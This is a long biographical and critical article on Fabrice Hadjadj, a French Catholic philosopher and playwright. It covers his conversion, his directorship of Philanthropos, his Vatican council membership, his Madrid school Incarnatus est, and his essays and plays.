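# Fabrice Hadjadj: French Catholic philosopher and playwright

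## Who is Fabrice Hadjadj, and how did he become a Catholic?

Fabrice Hadjadj (born 1971) is a French philosopher, essayist and playwright. He comes from a Jewish family of Tunisian origin, grew up an atheist, and became a Catholic in his twenties, in 1998 by most accounts. He has since published more than thirty books, including essays on death, sex, demons and the resurrection of the body, along with plays, art commentary and fiction for young readers. For about thirteen years he directed the Institut Philanthropos, a Catholic residential institute in Fribourg, Switzerland, where young adults spend a year studying what a human being is. In August 2025 he moved to Madrid to found Incarnatus est, a school on the same model (Navalpotro, 2026, *Fabrice Hadjadj creates an institute in Madrid to train "horticulturalists of culture"*). Many online biographies don't mention the move yet.

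Hadjadj is something of a celebrity among French Catholics. In 2016 the left-wing daily *Libération* called him the *maître à penser*, or leading thinker, of the "cathosphère", and in 2009 the mathematician and Fields Medallist Laurent Lafforgue said that no contemporary French-language writer interested him more. Universities paid him much less attention. *I know why the philosopher sings*, a scholarly article based partly on a long interview with him in July 2018, collects these tributes and notes that nobody had yet written a monograph on him. The article is admiring, and it gives the most detailed account of his early life and conversion.

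### Family, education and early reading

Hadjadj was born in Nanterre, a suburb west of Paris, to a family that had come to France by way of Tunisia. His parents were Sephardic Jews, descended from the Jewish communities of medieval Spain and Portugal. They were also Maoists, followers of Mao Zedong's revolutionary communism, which was fashionable among French students and intellectuals after 1968. They passed on a political doctrine to their son, who called himself an anarchist by his student days.

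Something of that upbringing stayed with him. In El Debate's *Fabrice Hadjadj*, a conversation that followed the Encuentro Madrid festival of 2021, the interviewer suggested that his conclusions owed a good deal to Marxist training. Hadjadj answered that of course he read Marx, but that he was no communist. He values Marx's insight, which he credits to Aristotle before him, that people live among material objects and that their tools and economy condition how they think. He made a related point to López Campos (2025) in *Fabrice Hadjadj*, an interview for the Catholic magazine *Omnes*. He argued that revolutionaries themselves had to read the ancients to get enough distance from their own time to criticise it, and that freedom therefore comes from tradition.

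Hadjadj graduated from the Institut d'études politiques in Paris (Sciences Po) and holds the agrégation in philosophy, according to *Fabrice Hadjadj*, his author profile on Cairn.info, the French platform for academic journals. The profile still lists him as head of Philanthropos. The agrégation is a prestigious, competitive state examination that qualifies those who pass it to teach a subject at a high level, and people who introduce Hadjadj to an audience tend to mention it. Neither Cairn.info nor *I know why the philosopher sings* gives the year he passed. At the time of that article, he was working on a doctoral thesis about Walker Percy, the American novelist and Catholic convert.

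Hadjadj calls himself a poet before a philosopher. Román Vaca (2023) notes in *El concepto de «carne» en la obra de Fabrice Hadjadj* that he began writing at the age of five. He writes to make something, and has never seen writing as a way to convey a message. He often does not know what he thinks until he has written it.

Hadjadj's early influences included the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who announced the death of God; Georges Bataille, who wrote about eroticism, excess and transgression; Louis-Ferdinand Céline, a great stylist and a notorious anti-Semite; and the novelist Michel Houellebecq, who writes about loneliness and sexual misery in the consumer society. These interests fit the usual description of the young Hadjadj as an atheist, anarchist and nihilist.

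He never gave up his earlier influences, though. He still acknowledges a debt to Nietzsche and praises Céline's language, which is striking for a Jewish writer. When he gave the 2018 Lenten lectures at Notre-Dame in Paris, one of the most visible platforms in French Catholicism, he cited Houellebecq more than any other living author. He also remains welcome in the secular literary world. Catherine Millet, known for her erotic memoir, appreciates his work, and her husband, the writer Jacques Henric, is a friend. *Fabrice Hadjadj*, an author's page on the Italian news site Il Sussidiario, lists him as a contributor to *Art press*, the contemporary-art magazine that Millet co-founded.

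Some of his early work appeared in *Immédiatement*, a literary and political review that ran from 1996 to 2004. Its varied contributors included Houellebecq, the satirical essayist Philippe Muray, the Christian anarchist Falk van Gaver and the libertarian-leaning socialist Jean-Claude Michéa. Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* (1924), a novel about a state that runs its citizens' lives by calculation, was especially important to Hadjadj and other young writers there. Several of the circle later became reference points for "integral ecology", the French Catholic movement that treats damage to nature and damage to human beings as one problem. The review began before Hadjadj's conversion in 1998 and continued for six years after it, and he could share its opposition to technical civilisation both as an anarchist and as a Catholic.

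Hadjadj resists being assigned to a group. When an interviewer for El Debate grouped him with French dissenters from progressivism such as Houellebecq, the philosopher Alain Finkielkraut and the polemicist Éric Zemmour, he replied that he was French, Catholic and a father, and did not necessarily belong to any current of thought. He doubted that the divisions between left and right, or revolution and counter-revolution, were still useful.

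In 1998 Hadjadj published a parody, *Traité de bouddhisme zen à l'usage du bourgeois d'Occident* ("treatise on Zen Buddhism for the use of the Western bourgeois"), under the name Tetsuo-Marcel Kato, a playful mix of Japanese and French. Little else about his writing before 1999 is easy to establish, and the research for *I know why the philosopher sings* failed to find a small number of early works even at the Bibliothèque nationale de France. The parody is not clear evidence that he was still an unbeliever, since an anarchist or a new Catholic could have enjoyed mocking the comfortable Westerner's Buddhism, and Hadjadj continued to mock it as a Catholic. According to Josemaría Carabante's profile of him, AragonLiberal.es' *Sin medias tintas*, Hadjadj thinks Christians must give up empty kinds of spirituality, including flirtations with Buddhism, if they want to rediscover their faith.

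### The conversion

Hadjadj does not much like to tell the story of his conversion. Carabante reports that he considers it immodest to talk about his personal experience of the supernatural, and he makes no show of his past or his conversion. This reticence is the main reason the published accounts are short and do not quite agree.

The fullest account of Hadjadj's conversion is in *I know why the philosopher sings*. He went into Saint-Séverin, a medieval church in the Latin Quarter of Paris, to mock the people worshipping there. Shortly afterwards his father fell dangerously ill. With his father apparently about to die, Hadjadj returned to the church and found himself called to pray. The article describes the conversion that followed as sudden but profound, and dates it to 1998. It gives no reference for the passage. Its author had interviewed Hadjadj at length, so the details may well come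 from him, but they are second-hand. The account leaves out what he prayed and whether his father recovered.

Near the end of *Réussir sa mort* (2005), his essay on dying well, Hadjadj writes of a man who must admit to a defeat so complete that "only the blood of a God can redeem him". The article suggests this may echo his prayer at Saint-Séverin, when as a young unbeliever he reached for something beyond his own convictions. This is possible, but the passage concerns the despair of a century of genocides, and Hadjadj does not present it as a memory.

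Saint-Séverin was a favourite haunt of Joris-Karl Huysmans, the novelist of decadence who became a Catholic in the 1890s. Huysmans later became an oblate, a lay person attached to a monastery, at the Benedictine abbey of Ligugé. Hadjadj was baptised at Solesmes, a Benedictine abbey in western France famous for its Gregorian chant. He also received instruction and spiritual guidance there and, like Huysmans, became an oblate, which he remains.

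A different account circulates in the Catholic press. Exaudi's *From Radical Atheism to the Beauty of the Cross*, a short devotional article from July 2026, places Hadjadj's conversion at age 24, in front of a statue of the Virgin Mary. It doesn't mention Saint-Séverin or his father's illness. It adds that he used to read the Bible only to ridicule it, which is consistent with his going to church to jeer. Hadjadj was born in 1971, so this account would date the conversion to 1995 or 1996, two or three years before the usual date.

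The two stories may describe one event. A Catholic church normally has a statue of the Virgin, so Hadjadj could have prayed before one at Saint-Séverin, and a journalist could have got his age wrong (he was 26 or 27 in 1998). Or they may describe two moments, a first turn towards faith in the mid-1990s and a decisive one later. Two facts slightly favour the second reading. The Catholic Church usually prepares adults for baptism over a year or more, so if he was baptised in 1998, his first prayer was probably earlier. And his first book as a Catholic, published in 1999, began as a series of Lenten lectures, which would have left him little time if he had been an atheist until 1998.

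*I know why the philosopher sings*, by contrast, dates the episode at Saint-Séverin itself to 1998 and calls the change sudden. Carabante, Navalpotro, Román Vaca and Il Sussidiario also give 1998, but biographical notes copy from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. None of these accounts quotes Hadjadj on the year or dates the baptism separately. Exaudi quotes him on the conversion, but only as saying that being a Christian had seemed impossible to him beforehand and that not being one has seemed impossible since. On this evidence, 1998 is the date to use. The age of 24 comes from a single brief article that cites no source for it. An earlier experience before a statue is possible but unconfirmed.

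Hadjadj's subjects changed less with his conversion than one might suppose. Román Vaca finds that as a young man he was already interested in the flesh, meaning the fact that human beings are bodies and cannot be understood apart from them. Conversion gave him a religious reason for this interest, because Christians hold that God took on flesh in Jesus. Her evidence comes from interviews in 2020 and 2021, and people tend to find continuity when they look back, but his early taste for Bataille also supports her finding.

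Hadjadj's tie to Solesmes has also shaped how he works. Benedictine monks make a lifelong promise of *conversatio morum*, usually translated as conversion of life. *I know why the philosopher sings* interprets all his writing as his own continuing conversion, which readers may join or not. This fits his insistence that he writes to produce something rather than to communicate. It fits less well with his public Lenten lectures and his book on how to speak about God today, and the article acknowledges the paradox that a writer who works so hard to unsettle his readers must have them in mind. The Benedictine influence is clearer in his teaching. López Campos describes Philanthropos, which mixes philosophy, theology and manual work, as strongly inspired by the Benedictine mentality. When Hadjadj presented the Madrid school, he held up as an example the monks who, in barbarous times, copied books,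 including pagan ones, and farmed the land instead of fighting.

### "A Jew with an Arab name"

Hadjadj's own label for himself is "un juif de nom arabe et de confession catholique": he is Jewish, his surname is Arabic and his religion is Catholicism. The phrase appears in his profile at one of his publishers, Éditions de Corlevour, and Musumeci (2018), in *Fabrice Hadjadj, a thinker on sex and integral ecology*, opens an interview by saying that he is known by this description. Jews lived for centuries in Arabic-speaking North Africa, and many had Arabic surnames. *I know why the philosopher sings* suggests that each part of the label is bound to offend some section of French opinion, and that this may help to explain why scholars have neglected him. The label does not seem to have hurt him much with the public, since Carabante says that his books sell very well.

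Hadjadj carefully describes himself as a Jew who professes the Catholic faith, not as a former Jew. Strictly, he converted from atheism rather than from another religion. The accounts of his childhood mention Mao but not a synagogue, and he may have come to know Jewish religious texts mainly as an adult.

When El Debate asked what Judaism had contributed to his thinking, Hadjadj said that his intellectual foundations are Jewish and that Catholicism is the *Ilustración* of Judaism. The Spanish word ordinarily refers to the Enlightenment, but it can also mean illumination. In his view, Jews and Christians share a God who makes himself known through events in history, not as an idea. From this he draws what he calls the Judaeo-Christian mystery: people become more carnal as they become more spiritual, and more deeply involved in history as they attend more to the eternal.

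Hadjadj gives the example of the Passover meal, where a Jewish family sits around a table with bread and wine and tells the story of the escape from slavery in Egypt. He sees the gathering as part of the liberation, since being free means being able to sit there and tell the story together. He describes Christ in the same terms, as an event that is also a supper. On this view, a Jew who becomes a Catholic remains within the Jewish tradition.

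Plenty of Jews would reject that. If Judaism finally becomes clear only in the light of Catholicism, then Judaism without it remains partly unclear, which is what the Church told Jews for many centuries. Hadjadj's formula is warmer, and he clearly means it as a tribute, but it still assumes that the Messiah has come. It explains why he feels no contradiction in his own case, but it gives a Jew who does not share his faith no reason to agree.

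His Jewishness shows in his work. In *La fede dei demoni*, a review of Hadjadj's prize-winning book on the faith of demons, Scaraffia observed that he sets midrash (the rabbis' commentary on scripture) and other rabbinic texts beside the Fathers of the Church, the Christian theologians of the first centuries. The murder of Europe's Jews also weighs on him. In *Réussir sa mort* he argues that the camps, though liberated in 1945, must not be allowed to reproduce themselves in the hearts of survivors through despair.

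## What has he done as a teacher, school director and Vatican adviser?

Hadjadj was a schoolteacher before he became a school director. An undated author's note on Il Sussidiario describes him as a teacher of philosophy and literature at Sainte-Jeanne-d'Arc, a private Catholic lycée (upper secondary school) in Brignoles, a small town in Provence. The note probably dates from around 2010, since it mentions a prize he won in 2006 and the articles listed beneath it include an interview about Benedict XVI and the Church's scandals. The note doesn't give his start date, so the years he taught there are unclear.

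It is less clear where Hadjadj has taught in Toulon, a port less than an hour's drive from Brignoles. *Hadjadj Fabrice*, an author page from the Roman academic publisher Urbaniana University Press, lists him as Professor of Philosophy and Literature at the University of Toulon. Other biographies mention a seminary or say only that he teaches in the city.

Hadjadj almost certainly did not hold a university chair. French universities normally expect a professor to have a doctorate, and he was still working on his in 2018. "Philosophy and literature" is also what he taught at Brignoles, and the French word *professeur* covers both schoolteachers and university professors, so a translator could easily have mistaken one for the other. The dates on the Urbaniana page are also unreliable. The page lists a book from 2019, yet describes him as teaching in Toulon while directing an institute in Switzerland,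 and as still sitting on a Vatican council that closed in 2016.

Hadjadj may plausibly have taught in a seminary, since the diocese of Fréjus-Toulon had one and he could have worked there for a few hours a week, but the claim comes without a date or a course. His post at the lycée in Brignoles is the only teaching job from these years that a biographer can state with any confidence.

### Philanthropos

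Nicolas Buttet, a Swiss priest, founded the Institut Philanthropos. He practised law and went into politics before his ordination, and also worked for Cardinal Etchegaray at the Vatican's council for justice and peace, according to the Zermatt Summit Foundation's *Father Nicolas Buttet*. He also founded and leads the Eucharistein Fraternity, a Catholic community.

Yves Semen, who has a doctorate from the Sorbonne and is known in France for his books on John Paul II's theology of the body, was an early director of the institute. University of St. Thomas' *Institut Philanthropos*, an undated entry in an American database of Catholic institutions, lists him as director. It also lists Nicolas Michel, a law professor at the University of Fribourg, as president, along with two representatives of the local bishop. Hadjadj therefore took over an established institute with ties to a university and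 a diocese.

The association that runs the institute has had entries in the Swiss commercial register since August 2007. According to its stated purpose, as republished from the register on graph.swiss, the institute aims to respond to recent discoveries in the life sciences and technology, and to economic and cultural globalisation, by contributing to an "integral" approach to the person that does justice to human dignity. It wants to do this with other believers and with people of no religion. Its research in anthropology (the study of what a human being is) is meant to proceed in the light of Christian faith and in dialogue with the contemporary world.

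The statutes also call for a general university-level programme that draws on Catholic philosophy and theology and several other sciences, with an approach that "will be spiritual". The institute gives priority to people who already work in the world or are preparing to, so it isn't a seminary and doesn't mainly train academics. The register data do not show when the association adopted this wording, which may well be older than Hadjadj's directorship. If so, the worry about technology that runs through his later work was already part of the institute's brief when he arrived.

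Students live for a year at Bourguillon, just outside Fribourg. The directory local.ch describes a programme with three "pillars": intellectual (philosophical and theological anthropology), spiritual (daily Mass, prayer and retreats) and fraternal (life in common). Students also do theatre, other arts and manual work. The University of Fribourg validates the year for 60 European (ECTS) credits, the normal load for a full-time academic year.

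Hadjadj told López Campos that most of those who come are students, unmarried and without a regular job. The institute has also taken engaged couples, and in 2024–25 it had its first married couple, who had no children. Hadjadj sees the year as practice for founding a community of one's own, so students are meant to leave afterwards.

Hadjadj directed the institute from about 2012 to 2025, and these dates are fairly firm. The Vatican already described him as director when it announced his appointment in February 2014, and he still held the post when López Campos interviewed him in May 2025. Navalpotro, writing in February 2026, says that he directed the institute for thirteen years. Counting back from his move to Madrid in August 2025 gives a start in 2012. Counting back from the article's date gives early 2013, and the register does show an unspecified change to the association's entry on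 25 January 2013.

His successor appears to be Yves-Marie Aubin, from Lyon. In June 2026, the register entry on graph.swiss listed Aubin as director, with power to sign for the association jointly with another officer. It also showed another change dated 23 February 2026, less than a week after Hadjadj presented his new school in Madrid. Aubin may have been added then, but the listing does not include details of the change. The institute does not seem to have made a public statement about the succession.

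### Learning to be free

Hadjadj's students come to study philosophy, but they also sing, act and do carpentry. He explained to López Campos that most talk about beauty treats it as a spectacle, while he wants his students to do things beautifully themselves, until the practice has entered their bodies and gestures. He thinks it is better to be "the poet of your own existence" than a lover of poetry.

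This reflects Hadjadj's view that freedom comes from tradition, which he also applies to reading Plato and Augustine. He thinks that learning a demanding art corrects the modern belief that people start out free and have nothing to learn. His example is the flamenco guitar. A beginner may touch any string he likes, but he becomes free to play flamenco only with a teacher and a living tradition. By "living" Hadjadj means that people still practise it, rather than that somebody has reconstructed it for ideological reasons.

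The argument is persuasive about guitars but harder to extend to a whole life, because guitarists largely agree on what good playing sounds like, while people disagree deeply about what living well means. Someone could accept that freedom takes training and still doubt that daily Mass is the right training. Hadjadj would presumably say that nobody can judge this from outside. He thinks people now receive so many words and signals that argument alone changes little, and he prefers Christ's invitation, "Come and see". He says he has seen life at Philanthropos transform people, but he is describing his own institute and does not say what became of its former students.

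Hadjadj also says that a guitarist needs no school or academic institution. This is an odd remark from a school director, but it helps explain why his institutes are residential. Students eat, garden and rehearse with their teachers for nine months, which makes them more like apprentices than a lecture audience.

Manual work is also meant to restore the use of the senses. Hadjadj takes the word *sense* literally and says that the crisis of meaning is a crisis of sensation before it is one of purpose. In a digital world, he says, we lose touch and smell, and our ears can pick out signals but can't listen. The workshops, musical instruments and long conversations around a table are a response to this loss. As for purpose, he thinks that only religious hope is left. In his view, modern people worked for a better society, and that project has produced threats worse than any before it. He thinks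 a person with an eternal hope can work without expecting tomorrow to be better, because God has asked human beings "to keep and cultivate the garden".

His argument is hasty, because the failure of one hope does not show that another is true, and many people without religion find reasons to plant trees they won't live to enjoy. But it explains clearly enough why his students dig vegetable beds.

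### The Pontifical Council for the Laity

In 2014 Hadjadj also acquired a role in Rome. Biographies call him sometimes a "member" and sometimes a "consultant" of the Pontifical Council for the Laity, the Vatican office that dealt with Catholics who are not clergy. He was a member. On 6 February 2014 the Holy See's news service, VIS (2014), published Pope Francis's appointments to the council in two separate lists. Hadjadj is among the fifteen new members, alongside seven cardinals and five other lay people. The other list names thirteen consultors, including the bishop of Fréjus-Toulon, Dominique Rey. National Catholic Register's *Archbishop Chaput U.S. Appointee to Vatican's Council on the Laity* likewise puts Hadjadj among the lay members. (VIS calls him "Dr.", but it gives that title to all six lay members, and he had no doctorate in 2018.)

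Paul VI created the council in 1967 to promote and coordinate lay people's part in the Church's mission. Its members, who included bishops, priests and lay men and women, met once a year in a plenary assembly, while its consultors gave advice on particular topics when asked, according to a Vatican text reproduced by the Emmanuel Community, a Catholic movement. Both members and consultors could loosely be called "advisers", but neither role made a person a Vatican official, and Hadjadj went on running his institute in Fribourg.

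Hadjadj was a member of the council for about two and a half years, time for two or three annual assemblies at most. There is no public record of what he said at them. An earlier round of appointments, in 2001, was for five years, according to the Holy See Press Office, and a term of that length would have lasted until early 2019. But in September 2016 Francis merged the council with its counterpart for the family into a new department, the Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life. The new body has its own members and consultors, most of whom Francis chose in 2018, according to its announcement *The Pope has nominated the members and consultors of the Dicastery*. Publicity for Hadjadj's Madrid school still called him a member of the old council in 2026, nearly ten years after it closed.

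### The move to Spain

By May 2025 Hadjadj and his wife, the actress Siffreine Michel, were planning a school in Spain. The idea seems to have been recent. Exaudi's *Incarnatus Est* (2026) reports that at the launch in February 2026 he joked that a year earlier he could not have imagined being there and speaking Spanish, which he had known only from "La Bamba". Navalpotro traces the initiative to a group of lay people who admired Hadjadj and wanted to bring Philanthropos to Spain, and from there to Latin America. Navalpotro calls this a transfer of the Swiss institute, but the Madrid school is better described as an offshoot, because the institute in Fribourg still has its own committee and director.

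The name comes from the Latin creed that Catholics recite at Mass, in which the Son of God "became incarnate", *incarnatus est*. Hadjadj connects it with Spain through Hosius of Córdoba, the fourth-century bishop who was a leading figure at the Council of Nicaea. According to another Exaudi article on the launch, Hadjadj said he had come to unearth Spaniards' own treasures rather than to lecture them. For him, the chief treasure was the conviction that our relationship with reality rests on embodiment, not information.

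The school occupies a former convent in Boadilla del Monte, west of Madrid. The plan was for forty students aged 18 to 28, with a few older exceptions, to live there for nine months from September 2026. They stay Monday to Friday and may go home at weekends. As in Fribourg, they study philosophical and theological anthropology. One day a week they go to the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria, a Catholic university in Madrid, which recognises the course for 60 ECTS credits. Besides Hadjadj, the teachers include Higinio Marín, Ángel Barahona and Salvador Antuñano, who also helped found the school.

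Prayer takes up a good part of the timetable, with daily Mass, Gregorian chant, spiritual direction and *lectio divina*, a slow and prayerful reading of scripture. Non-Catholics may apply, but Hadjadj said they must be "Catholic-friendly". Students share the housework and can choose among workshops, chiefly vegetable gardening and carpentry, but also sewing, ceramics, painting and poetry. The building has a café-bar, the Taberna Feliz ("happy tavern"), where people with Down's syndrome and other disabilities serve, and a "Lab-oratory" with artists' studios and a meeting place for contemporary thinkers. InfoVaticana's *Incarnatus Est* reports that the year was to begin on the Camino de Santiago, the pilgrim road to Compostela, and end with a pilgrimage to Covadonga in the mountains of Asturias.

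The school is a non-profit that depends on students' tuition and board fees. Its founders planned a crowdfunding campaign for scholarships. Coverage of the launch does not include the fee or the size of the scholarships, so it is hard to tell who can afford to attend. The Diocese of Getafe, which includes Boadilla, gave the school institutional support. Its bishop, Ginés García Beltrán, called the project pioneering in a video message and told the founders that they were at home.

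Students may not receive a degree. Navalpotro compares the year to a master's in humanities, but the announcements promise only credits. The columnist Eulogio López writes in *Incarnatus est* (Hispanidad, 2026) that the university will award the school's qualifications, but admits that he doesn't know what subject they will be in and doesn't much care. López has never met Hadjadj but has read several of his books, and he expects great things of a school where teachers and students live together. He writes that teaching people how to live is much harder than teaching mathematics.

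López's column appeared on 2 August 2026, a month before term. No later account confirms that the school opened in September or gives enrolment figures, so forty is only the number of places announced. Hadjadj was already using the title of director in April, when the programme for CEU-CEFAS's conference *Congreso La Sacralidad del Mundo* listed him as director of Incarnatus est and as the opening speaker.

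### Gardeners and soldiers

When Hadjadj launched a school in Madrid to revive the humanities, with a bishop's blessing, he rejected the label "culture war", which many Spanish conservatives use for their struggle against progressive ideas. According to Navalpotro, he thinks the phrase assumes that we still live in modernity, with its opposing camps. In his view, modernity lost its faith and then its reason, so the division into those camps no longer describes anything. He also denies that there are two cultures, a Catholic one and a hostile one, which could fight each other or hold a dialogue. He believes there is only culture, and that it is threatened by "dataism", his word for the reduction of everything to calculation.

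Hadjadj compared culture to a garden. If everybody stands guard in front of it, he said, nobody looks after what is growing there. "Meanwhile, the plants wither," Exaudi quotes him as saying. He wants Catholics to give up the mentality of a besieged fortress, and says that Christ has already won and doesn't need defenders. The school should therefore train "gardeners of culture". Miguel Gabián, another of its founders, spoke of forming Christians who can wrestle patiently with the ideas of the time, without a soldier's aggression or defensiveness. The same approach applies in the classroom, where Hadjadj said it is good to learn things for their own sake and not only to win arguments.

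This annoyed some of the people most likely to support him. Within a week Balén and Landetxea (2026), in *Fabrice Hadjadj, or why we don't want a war of gardeners*, called the school promising and its director a man of deep faith, but objected to setting gardeners against soldiers. A harsher reply, InfoVaticana's *Antipolitical Christianity* (2026), compares Hadjadj to the philosopher Jean Hyppolite, who in an exchange with the political theorist Julien Freund in the 1960s wished to be left to tend his garden. Freund replied that Hyppolite had no say in the matter, because anyone who decided to be his enemy would not let him garden.

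Freund's point is a good one, as the history of the monks Hadjadj admires shows. Lombard raiders destroyed Monte Cassino, Saint Benedict's own monastery, within a few decades of his death. Communities like his need defences, or at least neighbours who leave them alone. But Benedict's rule outlived the building because enough people had learned to live by it, and military defence alone would not have achieved that.

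Hadjadj and his critics are closer than their metaphors suggest. He asks where the gardeners will come from if everyone is a soldier, which doesn't mean he wants to abolish soldiers. The critics do disagree with his stronger remark that Christ needs no defenders. Still, the verse of Genesis he likes to cite tells Adam both to cultivate the garden and to keep it, and the Hebrew verb for "keep" also means to guard. Hadjadj still uses some martial language, speaking of a battle between culture and dataism and of "reconquering", from Spain, the meaning of a globalised world. His students were to finish their year at Covadonga, which in Spanish tradition is the site of the battle that began the Christian reconquest of the peninsula.

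## What has he written, and how do the books and plays work?

Hadjadj has published something in most years since his conversion. Essays make up the largest part of his work, but he has also written plays, songs, commentaries on paintings, and a fantasy trilogy for teenagers. He also writes for newspapers, notably *Le Figaro* and the Italian Catholic daily *Avvenire*. His journal articles on Cairn.info cover subjects as different as Mozart and French secularism.

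The table lists his main works from 1999 onwards. Catalogues give dates that differ by a year for a few of them, including *Puisque tout est en voie de destruction* and *Résurrection, mode d'emploi*.

| Year | Title | Kind | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | *Et les violents s'en emparent* | Essay, from Lenten lectures | |
| 2002 | *À quoi sert de gagner le monde* | Play about Saint Francis Xavier | |
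| 2002 | *La Terre, chemin du ciel* | Essay | |
| 2003 | *La Salle capitulaire* | Monologues for an exhibition by Gérard Breuil | |
| 2004 | *Passion-Résurrection* | The play *Gabbatha*, with paintings by Arcabas | |
| 2005 | *Réussir sa mort* | Essay | Grand prix catholique de littérature, 2006 |
| 2006 | *Massacre des innocents* | Play | |
| 2008 | *La Profondeur des sexes* | Essay | |
| 2008 | *L'Agneau mystique* | Art book on the Ghent altarpiece | Prix du cercle Montherlant–Académie des Beaux-Arts, 2008 |
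| 2009 | *La Foi des démons* | Essay | Prix de littérature religieuse, 2010 |
| 2009 | *Pasiphaé* | Play | |
| 2010 | *Le Jugement dernier* | Art book on the Beaune altarpiece | |
| 2011 | *Le Paradis à la porte* | Essay on joy | |
| 2011 | *Job* | Play | |
| 2012 | *Comment parler de Dieu aujourd'hui?* | Essay | |
| 2013 | *Puisque tout est en voie de destruction* | Essays | |
| 2013 | *Jeanne et les posthumains* | Play about a technological dystopia | |
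| 2015 | *L'Aubaine d'être né en ce temps* | Essay | |
| 2016 | *Résurrection, mode d'emploi* | Essay | Prix des libraires Siloë-Pèlerin, 2017 |
| 2017 | *Être clown en 99 leçons* | Mock guidebook and story | |
| 2017 | *Dernières nouvelles de l'homme (et de la femme aussi)* | Essays | |
| 2017 | *Nos vies quotidiennes* | Album of songs | |
| 2018 | *Culture et évangélisation* | Lenten lectures at Notre-Dame | |
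| 2019 | *À moi la gloire* | Essay | |
| 2020 onwards | *L'Attrape-malheur* | Fantasy trilogy for teenagers | |
| 2024 | *Des loups déguisés en agneaux* | Two essays on abuse in the Church | |
| 2024 | *Écologie tragique* | Essay | |

Catholic or religious juries awarded three of the four prizes. The fourth, from the Académie des Beaux-Arts, went to a book about a painting. The Spanish publisher Ediciones Encuentro, on its page for *Lobos disfrazados de corderos*, also lists the Cardinal Lustiger prize of the Académie française, but gives neither the year nor the winning book.

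### The essays

*Et les violents s'en emparent* ("and the violent take it by force") takes its title from a saying of Jesus about the kingdom of heaven, and alludes to Flannery O'Connor's novel *The Violent Bear It Away*. Hadjadj tells Catholics that belonging to the Church does not excuse them from fighting for the kingdom. By violence he means refusing to make comfortable terms with the world, in the tradition of Léon Bloy and Georges Bernanos, French Catholic writers who were scathing about respectable believers. It was a bold message from a new convert, and he sounds much more like a soldier here than like the gardener of 2026.

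*Réussir sa mort* ("making a success of your death") parodies the self-help book. Hadjadj argues that nobody can succeed at dying the way people succeed at a career, because dying takes away the powers that success requires. In his view, those who admit this helplessness can turn to God.

Hadjadj's best witness is Jean-Marc Leblanc, a special-needs teacher at the lycée where Hadjadj once taught. Leblanc had a major heart attack and, believing he was about to die, found that he was simply scared and could not abandon himself to God as pious books recommend. Afterwards he wondered whether it might be arrogant to think one could perform that last act by one's own power. He told Hadjadj that he had become a beggar. Hadjadj connects this with Saint Paul's three unanswered prayers for relief and concludes that a refusal from heaven can itself be a gift.

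In *La Profondeur des sexes*, subtitled "for a mysticism of the flesh", Hadjadj attacks the sexual revolution for making sex shallow. He thinks the body and its power to conceive children have a spiritual meaning that both prudes and libertines miss. In a passage translated by the Polish review *Christianitas*, he describes an ancient gnostic sect that considered procreation worse than murder, since a murderer at least frees a soul from matter. He writes that today's hedonist seems at first to have nothing in common with the sect, but he evidently means that both would prefer sex not to produce children.

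The comparison is clever, but a couple who use contraception need not despise the body, and may well want children later. The sect is also a questionable example. Hadjadj describes its members eating aborted foetuses at a sacred meal. Epiphanius, a fourth-century bishop who spent his career denouncing heretics, told a very similar story, which many historians distrust.

*La Foi des démons* is better argued. In Mark's Gospel the demons recognise Jesus as the Son of God while his disciples still struggle to believe in him. By Scaraffia's account, Hadjadj concludes that the demons have a perfectly certain faith without any trust. The disciples' unbelief is less bad, because ignorance and slow wits excuse it and their hearts are at least involved. So an atheist may be in a better state than a believer who has all the right opinions and loves nobody.

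Hadjadj then identifies the devil's characteristic sin as self-sufficiency, the wish to do good by one's own strength and to plan well-being "without surprise". He finds this sin in modern utopias and in Thomas Malthus, the Anglican clergyman who, in Hadjadj's view, anticipated Marx by trying to explain population through fixed laws. As a remedy, Hadjadj proposes singing the Creed as a declaration of love rather than a list of doctrines.

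Hadjadj's point about loveless certainty is good, and he directs it at his own side. His attack on planning is too hasty. Doctors and officials eradicated smallpox by planning, and they wanted to avoid surprises. Hadjadj could reply that he condemns only the ambition to root out *all* evil unaided. But then the charge would apply only to a few real utopians, whereas he uses it against modern life more broadly.

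*Résurrection, mode d'emploi* ("resurrection: a user's manual") is another mock handbook, whose title recalls Georges Perec's novel *La Vie mode d'emploi*. Hadjadj reflects on the risen Christ of the Gospels, who cooks fish on a beach and lets Mary Magdalene mistake him for the gardener. He argues that resurrection concerns how people live now, among ordinary things, as well as what happens after death.

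### The ineffable, the unsayable and the clown

Hadjadj set out his ideas about language in *Comment parler de Dieu aujourd'hui?* ("how to speak of God today"), which he subtitled an "anti-manual of evangelisation". He starts with ordinary things, which he thinks can leave us speechless for two opposite reasons. A father watching his child sleep may feel that there is more in front of him than he could ever put into words, which Hadjadj calls the ineffable. The father may also remember that the child will die one day. Hadjadj calls this the unsayable (*l'indicible*), where words fail because of loss, insufficiency or death, and says it leaves "an aftertaste of bitterness".

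Hadjadj thinks people answer the ineffable with song and the unsayable with prayer. He treats song and prayer as moods that any kind of writing can have, not only hymns and litanies, so a page of an essay may be either.

The French philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch had already paired the words "unsayable" and "ineffable" in a 1961 book on music. *I know why the philosopher sings*, an article from Aston University in the journal *Logos*, instead traces Hadjadj's use of them to Damascius, a Neoplatonist of late antiquity, but notes that Hadjadj applies them to finite things and not to God. Jankélévitch seems the likelier source, because he drew nearly the same distinction as Hadjadj. He linked the unsayable with death, about which there is nothing to say, and the ineffable with things one could go on speaking about for ever.

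The article also compares Hadjadj with Charles Taylor, the Canadian philosopher who wrote *A Secular Age* (2007). Taylor describes moments of fullness, when life seems richer and deeper, and moments of exile, when that richness seems lost. He says most people find a stable middle condition between the two, in which they get on with everyday life, and Hadjadj places a clown in that middle condition.

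Hadjadj's clown is a Christian trying to talk about God. He cannot put the infinite into words, and he wears Christ like a costume several sizes too big. Just as he is about to speak of heaven, he trips on the trouser leg and falls. Hadjadj thinks the fall does him good, because people who deal with great matters such as glory or death easily become proud of their familiarity with them.

The clown also appears in a play, *Solo pour un clown*, and is the subject of a book, *Être clown en 99 leçons* ("how to be a clown in 99 lessons"). Hadjadj made this guidebook useless on purpose, because he holds that a true clown hardly knows he is one. It turns into an essay on wonder and then, at Lesson 52, into the story of a clown's courtship, marriage and conversion. The clown sees the letters IHS, the traditional monogram of Jesus, and takes them to mean *Je suis hors service*, "I am out of order".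 By the end he goes door to door as an evangelist with his wife and their daughter, who has Down's syndrome. He rings at Hadjadj's own door, and Hadjadj expects to send him away.

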